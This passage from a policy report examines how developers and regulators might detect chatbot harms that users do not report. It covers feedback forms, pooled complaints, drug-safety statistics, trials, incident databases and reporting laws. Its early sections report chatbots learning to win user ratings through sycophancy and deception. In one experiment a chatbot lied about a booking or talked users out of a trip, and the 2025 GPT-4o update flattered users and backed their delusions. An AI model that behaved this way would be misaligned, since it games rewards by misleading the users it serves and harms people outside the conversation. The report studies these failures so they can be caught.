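The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

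The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. The chatbot was also much weaker than current ones, although larger models, up to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, showed the same pattern. A company that combines ratings with checks for accuracy and safety would reward its chatbot less for pleasing users in inaccurate or harmful ways.

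Paid reviewers are probably harder to exploit individually than users, because a chatbot usually has no information about the reviewer who will judge its answer. It often has a lot of information about its users, especially if it has access to earlier conversations. That information makes a personal assistant useful, but it could also help the assistant learn which people will reward flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

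OpenAI encountered this problem when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

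Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results. It released the model, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

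Many users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

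OpenAI had therefore used user feedback both to justify releasing the update and to recognise that it had gone wrong. The A/B test showed mainly whether people liked the answers they received. Public complaints let other people judge those answers too, including people who had not enjoyed the flattery or been taken in by it. OpenAI rolled the update back three or four days after releasing it, which is very fast compared with most of the products in this report. But the flattery was extreme, and a smaller shift might have pleased the testers just as much without prompting complaints.

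In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called using thumbs-up data at all "risky" because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI did not give up on ratings, but promised to put much more weight on long-term satisfaction. It also said it would block future releases over similar problems even when the A/B tests looked good.

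### Would it help to watch who comes back?

Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up. One possible measure is whether people return, since someone who keeps getting bad advice might eventually leave. But people also return to products out of habit, and they may return because the product flatters them.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI over eight rounds.

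In the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose reply took their side.

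Participants still preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality and saying they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions. In the live conversations, that difference was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. A developer that switched from thumbs ratings to return visits could therefore reward the same behaviour.

Part of the problem is that people may not recognise flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as objective, fair or honest. People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

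The study measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did. Someone who enjoyed the AI's support at first might lose patience with it after the quarrel got worse. The study also compared support with disapproval, without a neutral option, so some of the preference could be a dislike of criticism. In the live experiment, the researchers couldn't know who was at fault, so the AI may have been giving good advice when it told some participants they were right.

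Commercial chatbots seem to take the user's side too often. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models supported the writer in 51% of cases. Reddit users can misjudge, but they are unlikely to have been wrong in about half of these cases.

The researchers argue that companies have little incentive to fix sycophancy, because it encourages people to use their products. OpenAI's rollback is evidence that a company will sometimes remove it anyway. It is much weaker evidence that companies will remove milder sycophancy, which users may mistake for a fair opinion.

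### When users wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested again, this time to defend the old model. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers had asked it to. The head of ChatGPT had not expected the backlash, according to the introduction to his interview, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*.

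OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Some had good practical reasons to complain, such as a creative project that depended on the old model. But on 4 August, just before replacing GPT-4o, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people most at risk from that failure may have been among those most upset to lose the model.

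The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in August was not the one it had withdrawn in April, so the two protests were not direct opposites. Users could reasonably dislike the April version's flattery and still miss GPT-4o's usual manner. But OpenAI could not have judged from the number of complaints whether to act on them. It removed something harmful when it listened to users in April, but when it listened again in August, it restored something that may have helped some people and harmed others.

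OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company explained that newer models now had the improvements people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because most users could not have chosen it. After the protests, OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Even 0.1% may be a large group. ChatGPT had about 250 million daily mobile users a few weeks later, and 0.1% of them would be 250,000 people. The percentage also doesn't show whether those people used GPT-4o to write novels or depended on it for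 company, which would matter a great deal in deciding how to withdraw it.

### The case for listening to users

Ratings miss some harms, but they are very useful for finding faults that users can see. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and thousands of users will try things that no tester would have thought of.

Ratings also give users some say in how a chatbot treats them. Without that, developers may become paternalistic, overriding users' choices for what they think is the users' own good. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give a direct answer. Many people would welcome that, but someone who has thought about it for months and wants a frank opinion might find it condescending. By January 2026, the company was promising fewer "preachy" responses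 and spoke of "treating adults like adults".

An example from Sharma and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide which answers are disempowering. A user with a report due at 5pm hadn't eaten by 1pm, felt unable to think straight, and asked the AI to decide what to do. One answer told them to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user, asking what sounded more doable. The researchers classed the first answer as disempowering. The preference model scored it at 0.838 and the other at −0.139, a gap that, under the usual formula, predicts that about 73% of people would prefer the first.

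The preference model was arguably right, since the user had asked for a decision, the advice was sensible and very little was at stake. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't always harmful, and that high ratings for risky conversations could partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also argue that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower that user, even if its intentions are good. A developer could disempower users in the same way by deciding which kinds of advice they ought not to ask for.

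Developers' own judgement has other weaknesses. A company's staff are far less varied than its users, and they have a commercial interest in the product. OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, admitted that no single default personality could suit them all. Its testers were right about the sycophantic update, but their objection was vague, and such hunches will sometimes be wrong.

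But the argument from choice is weaker when people don't know what they are choosing. The simulated traveller who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that didn't exist did not choose to be deceived. Neither did the Claude users who approved of conversations that left them with false beliefs, unless they would still have approved after learning the truth. Correcting a factual error respects these people's choices better than following their ratings. The break-up question is harder because there may be no factual error to correct.

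The objection to paternalism also doesn't apply when the harm falls on someone else. If a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, he may give the response a thumbs-up and come back the next day, but his sister can't rate it.

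## Which other signals could reveal harms that users do not report?

Developers and regulators can look for unreported harm by asking users better questions, pooling reports from many people, following users for weeks or months, and collecting accounts of serious incidents. They can also hear from people who were affected by the product but never chose to use it, like the sister who didn't get her apology. Drug regulators have long used some of these methods, but they still don't hear about most of the harm that drugs cause.

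### Better feedback forms

Many AI products make it hard for users to report even the harms they notice. Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 popular products for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) and found that eight had no way to give feedback on their AI features. Forms that listed problems to choose from always included quality problems, such as irrelevant or inaccurate answers, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content.

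Frik and colleagues worked with eBay to design a new form and watched 13 eBay users try it. Some of those who had to report a serious problem first skipped the thumbs icons and searched the menus for something more official. The word "unsafe" made people think of physical danger rather than online harassment. Participants also doubted they could recognise a legal or privacy violation. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs, adding a short list of problems and a comment box, and offering a separate "Report a problem" link.

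A form like this should help a developer understand why somebody clicked thumbs down. But the study tested whether people could use the form, not whether eBay learned about more harms. A form also can't help users who haven't noticed anything wrong.

Asking users for more detail may also change what they think of the product. In an experiment reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people checked a simulated system that marked human faces in photographs and was right 80% of the time. Some only said whether each result was correct, while others also had to fix the mistakes. Those who fixed mistakes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, although it hadn't changed.

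The paper's abstract reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. An earlier study by the same team had found both effects, but the new experiment reused some of its data, so the two are not independent. In two further experiments, with 238 people in total, participants corrected a system's choice of the words that best showed what a text was about. This had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

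Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors better after correcting them, and that choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the system than fixing its mistakes. If so, a developer that asks users to correct factual errors might get better data but reduce their confidence in the system. That could make users more careful in a useful way, or it could discourage them from using a system that is usually right.

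### Pooling reports from many people

A rejected loan applicant can't tell from one decision whether the bank's software discriminates, but comparing reports from a hundred rejected applicants might reveal it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting such reports about AI systems. People who think a system has harmed them report what happened, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier model. Unlike monitoring of the r/ChatGPT forum, this relies on reports that people deliberately submit about a specific system.

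The developer, a customer or an outsider could run the scheme. OpenAI could act on reports about ChatGPT immediately, but it could also ignore them or keep the findings to itself. A hospital that uses an AI scribe could warn its doctors and put pressure on the supplier. A government body or charity would be more independent, but it would know less about the system and couldn't fix it, and a charity may also run out of money.

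Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the evidence comes from similar projects. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its system because of the study. FairFare, which pools pay records from rideshare drivers, had a clearer effect, helping drivers organise and contributing to new legislation.

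Someone needs to look for patterns in complaints once they have been collected. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks and lenders to the companies, which must respond. Dai and colleagues argue that this approach focuses on settling individual cases, and they know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together. The bureau has said that complaints inform its supervision and enforcement, so the complaints may have had more influence than outsiders can see. Academic researchers have found troubling trends in the same data.

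Social media already pools complaints roughly. Posts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update spread quickly, partly because the flattery affected so many people and was easy to joke about, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions after long use of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not acknowledge such failures until August. That problem was harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suggest that individual stories also put less pressure on the company than many similar posts.

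A formal reporting scheme could help less entertaining harms get fairer attention. It would still depend on people knowing about it and bothering to use it, and some groups report problems much more often than others. People can also organise false reports, just as they flood a film or game with bad reviews.

### How drug regulators find side effects

A drug trial may include a few thousand people, too few to reveal a side effect that harms one patient in 50,000. Regulators therefore collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and companies describe suspected reactions to a drug already on sale. After doctors noticed heart inflammation in some people who had received a Covid-19 vaccine, researchers used reports from a similar US system for vaccines to show that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men.

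Most adverse drug reactions never reach official reporting systems. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many were in the official records. In the median study, 94% were missing, and in the middle half of the studies the share ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions, the median was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of which had reached the national monitoring programme.

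If chatbot users reported harm at similar rates, ten reports could represent about 170 cases at the median, or 56 to 500 across that middle range. The rate for chatbots is unknown, but it could well be lower because a chatbot user usually has no doctor to recognise the problem and report it.

Regulators can still learn something by comparing products. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe methods for finding a drug that appears in reports of a particular reaction more often than expected. The same arithmetic would work for AI. Suppose a public body has received 1,000 reports about chatbots:

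| | Reports of worsening delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All other chatbots | 30 | 870 | 900 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of X's reports that mention delusions with the share for other chatbots:

PRR = (10 / 100) / (30 / 900) = 10% / 3.3% = 3

Delusions are therefore three times as common in reports about X as in reports about its rivals. To see whether chance could easily explain the difference, analysts often calculate a chi-squared statistic, which grows as the counts move further from what they would expect if the product and the harm were unrelated. With a standard correction for small numbers, it is:

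1,000 × (|10 × 870 − 90 × 30| − 500)² / (100 × 900 × 40 × 960) = 8.8

A common rule counts the result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4 and there are at least three reports. Chatbot X meets all three conditions.

The signal doesn't mean that X is three times as dangerous. The table leaves out everyone who used a chatbot without reporting anything, so the ten reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million. News coverage could also have prompted X's users to report delusions that users of other chatbots kept to themselves.

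Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If X's users sent in another 200 reports about slow replies, delusions would account for 10 of 300 reports, or 3.3%, and the PRR would drop to 1, although users would be no safer. A company could produce this effect deliberately by encouraging its customers to report trivial faults.

Checking many combinations produces many false alarms by chance. If analysts checked 1,000 pairs of products and harms with no real connection, roughly 20 could show an excess large enough to give a chi-squared of 4, though the other two conditions would remove some. Researchers can use a stricter statistical test to limit false alarms, but it will also miss more real harms. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies such a test to reports about antibiotics in Japan.

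So drug regulators treat a signal as a reason to investigate. They check whether the reaction is already known, and then experts read the individual reports to see whether the cases are well documented, resemble one another and plausibly point to the drug. If the suspicion remains, regulators look for better evidence elsewhere. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies skip these steps and treat the ratio as proof of a risk.

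For chatbot X, an investigator would want to read the conversations, find out whether each person had delusions before using it, and test the same version of the model. Testing could be difficult because the company may have replaced that version by then. Reports about chatbots would need to record the date and, if possible, the version.

### Following users for longer

A developer could ask people to rate advice days or weeks after they receive it, once they have seen some of its effects. Somebody who liked a chatbot's draft of a letter to their landlord could later say whether the landlord made the repairs. Claude users gave low ratings to conversations in which they often regretted following the AI, but this only weakly supports the idea, because the researchers found those conversations partly by looking for regret.

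Delayed ratings also have problems. People who had a very good or very bad result may be more likely to answer. Users may also end up rating their luck, since a reckless investment tip can make more money than a sensible one. A person who has accepted a conspiracy theory may still be grateful for it a month later.

Randomised trials can find harms that users never notice, because researchers measure the outcome themselves and have a comparison group. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Yet they didn't think they had learned less, and they would presumably have rated the chatbot highly during practice. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the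 drop in exam results.

Effects on wellbeing are harder to test. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported on a four-week trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT. People who used it more tended to be lonelier at the end. But the researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show how they would have felt without one. The Facebook experiment described earlier avoided both problems by paying a random selection of users to leave.

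Trials of this kind need many participants. Leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and a simple trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A trial of that size would still be too small to reliably detect rare disasters. If a chatbot caused a severe mental health crisis in one user in 10,000, a group of 2,000 users would have about an 82% chance of containing no cases. Trials are therefore better than spontaneous reports at detecting common, gradual effects, but worse at detecting rare, dramatic ones.

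### Complaints from people who never chose the product

Dai and colleagues would let a reporting scheme accept reports from anyone an AI system affects, including patients and the families of chatbot users. These people may have no account with the AI company, so they need a way to complain without logging in. A relative may notice a delusion that the user can't recognise, though relatives can also misjudge what they see or complain about a harmless habit.

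The Take It Down Act, a US law passed in 2025, provides one such route. It lets people ask a website or social network to remove an intimate image of them published without their consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, sites have had 48 hours to take the image down. This can limit the damage, but the site does not have to tell the company whose AI made the image, so that company may never learn of the harm. Critics worry that people will use false requests to remove lawful material, because sites have little time to check.

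In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, can complain to a national authority. This right is of little use to people who don't know that AI was involved, such as a job applicant rejected by a company's software. The Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only from December 2027.

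### What AI incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents cover many harms to people who weren't users. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit group launched in November 2020. By October 2025 it contained more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for a Georgetown University research centre. Hoffmann found harm from deliberate misuse, technical faults, poor human supervision, and systems that worked as intended but in an unsuitable setting.

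Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from this database and a similar one. In most cases, the harm fell on people other than the user. An earlier study of 639 AI incidents found the opposite. The difference could be real, since generative AI makes it easy to impersonate strangers or fake pictures of them. But some of it may come from the methods, because the earlier study used a language model to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand.

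Some of the harms may not have happened, because Li and colleagues assumed the worst when a report didn't give the outcome. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether that was the right decision, so the researchers treated it as wrong.

The incidents in these databases mostly come from news stories, and journalists prefer striking events to dull ones. A fake video of a celebrity is much more likely to appear than a payroll system that makes small mistakes. The databases also record separate events, so they tend to miss harm that builds up gradually. Hoffmann's examples include students who learn less because they rely too much on AI, and AI companions that damage human relationships.

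These databases are useful for discovering what can go wrong but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many times people used the systems safely. A rise in entries could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists have become more interested.

### Which incidents must companies report?

Companies may know about harms that journalists never hear about. The EU and California now require some companies to report harms to the authorities, but the rules in force in December 2026 mainly cover severe harms from the most powerful models.

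| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models that the Act treats as a systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Applied from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants | Deaths, serious harm to health and other serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Little practical effect until the main high-risk rules apply |
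| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | How often they referred users to crisis services, once a year | In force since January 2026, with the first reports due from July 2027 |

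The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI through an amendment that came into force in July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow.

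California's SB 53 covers a narrow range of harms, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophe that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would probably not cover a chatbot that gradually made thousands of users more isolated. SB 243 comes closer to that problem, but the number of referrals is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the chatbot has become better at recognising distress.

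A company can report only what it knows, and a legal duty to report may discourage it from looking for harms. It can also describe an incident misleadingly. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. Regulators therefore need to be able to inspect a company's records and compare its reports with those from other sources.

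### Why the law can work when customers stay

A court can make a company pay for harm even if the company never loses a customer. In the invented example at the start of this report, an AI tool was worth 10 a week to its user, the next best option was worth 5, and a failure caused a loss of 200. If the loss fell on a stranger, a selfish user never switched.

Now suppose the weekly risk is 3% and the company must compensate every victim. It will owe an average of 6 per user each week. If it adds this to the price, the tool is worth only 4 to the user, who switches to the alternative even without caring about the stranger. The company would do better to make the tool safer. If spending 1 per user each week cut the risk to 1%, the total cost would fall from 6 to 3, and the user would stay.

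This works only if victims can win their cases. If only one in ten received compensation, the company would owe 0.6 a week without the fix. With the fix, it would owe 0.2 and spend another 1, so leaving the tool dangerous would save it money. Many AI harms are hard to prove in court, especially when a distressed person had other problems or a bad decision had several causes. Others are too small to sue over. Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell, who argue against product liability for widely sold goods, estimate that legal and administrative costs are about as large as the money victims receive.

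Lawsuits can also reveal what a company's staff knew about a risk, because a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. Tobacco litigation made many such documents public, but only after cigarettes had been killing people for decades.

A regulator can act before any victim sues, either by ordering a change to every product at once, as the United States did with seat belts, or by banning a use altogether. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's July amendment has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban protects people like the women in Grok's pictures even if demand for such images keeps growing, as long as authorities can find and punish the companies that break it.

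### Costs, privacy and mistakes

All these measures cost money, much of it after data collection, when experts have to read reports, contact people and rule out other explanations. A large AI company can afford a safety team, but a small one might have to drop a useful product. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring more from companies with many users or riskier products, though a small company can also do serious harm.

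Investigating a harm can invade people's privacy. A report linking a chatbot to delusions is hard to check without the conversation, which may include medical details or a friend's secrets. In the eBay study, only two of the 13 participants mentioned that information they hadn't typed in, such as their location or purchase history, might accompany their feedback. A company could ask permission and remove names, but without names, investigators might be unable to contact the person to find out what happened next.

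False alarms can do harm too. If a regulator restricts a chatbot after a misleading signal, people who found it helpful lose it, and some may move to a worse one. Rivals or political campaigners could create such a signal on purpose. Checking a sample of reports against conversation records would catch some fabricated ones, but it would help less against a campaign that encouraged people to report real but trivial faults.

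Regulators also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. American health officials once promoted low-tar cigarettes, and an official committee cleared leaded petrol in 1926. A regulator can be too strict as well. If it wrongly blocks an AI system that would have caught cancers earlier, the patients it would have helped will probably never know, so they won't complain.
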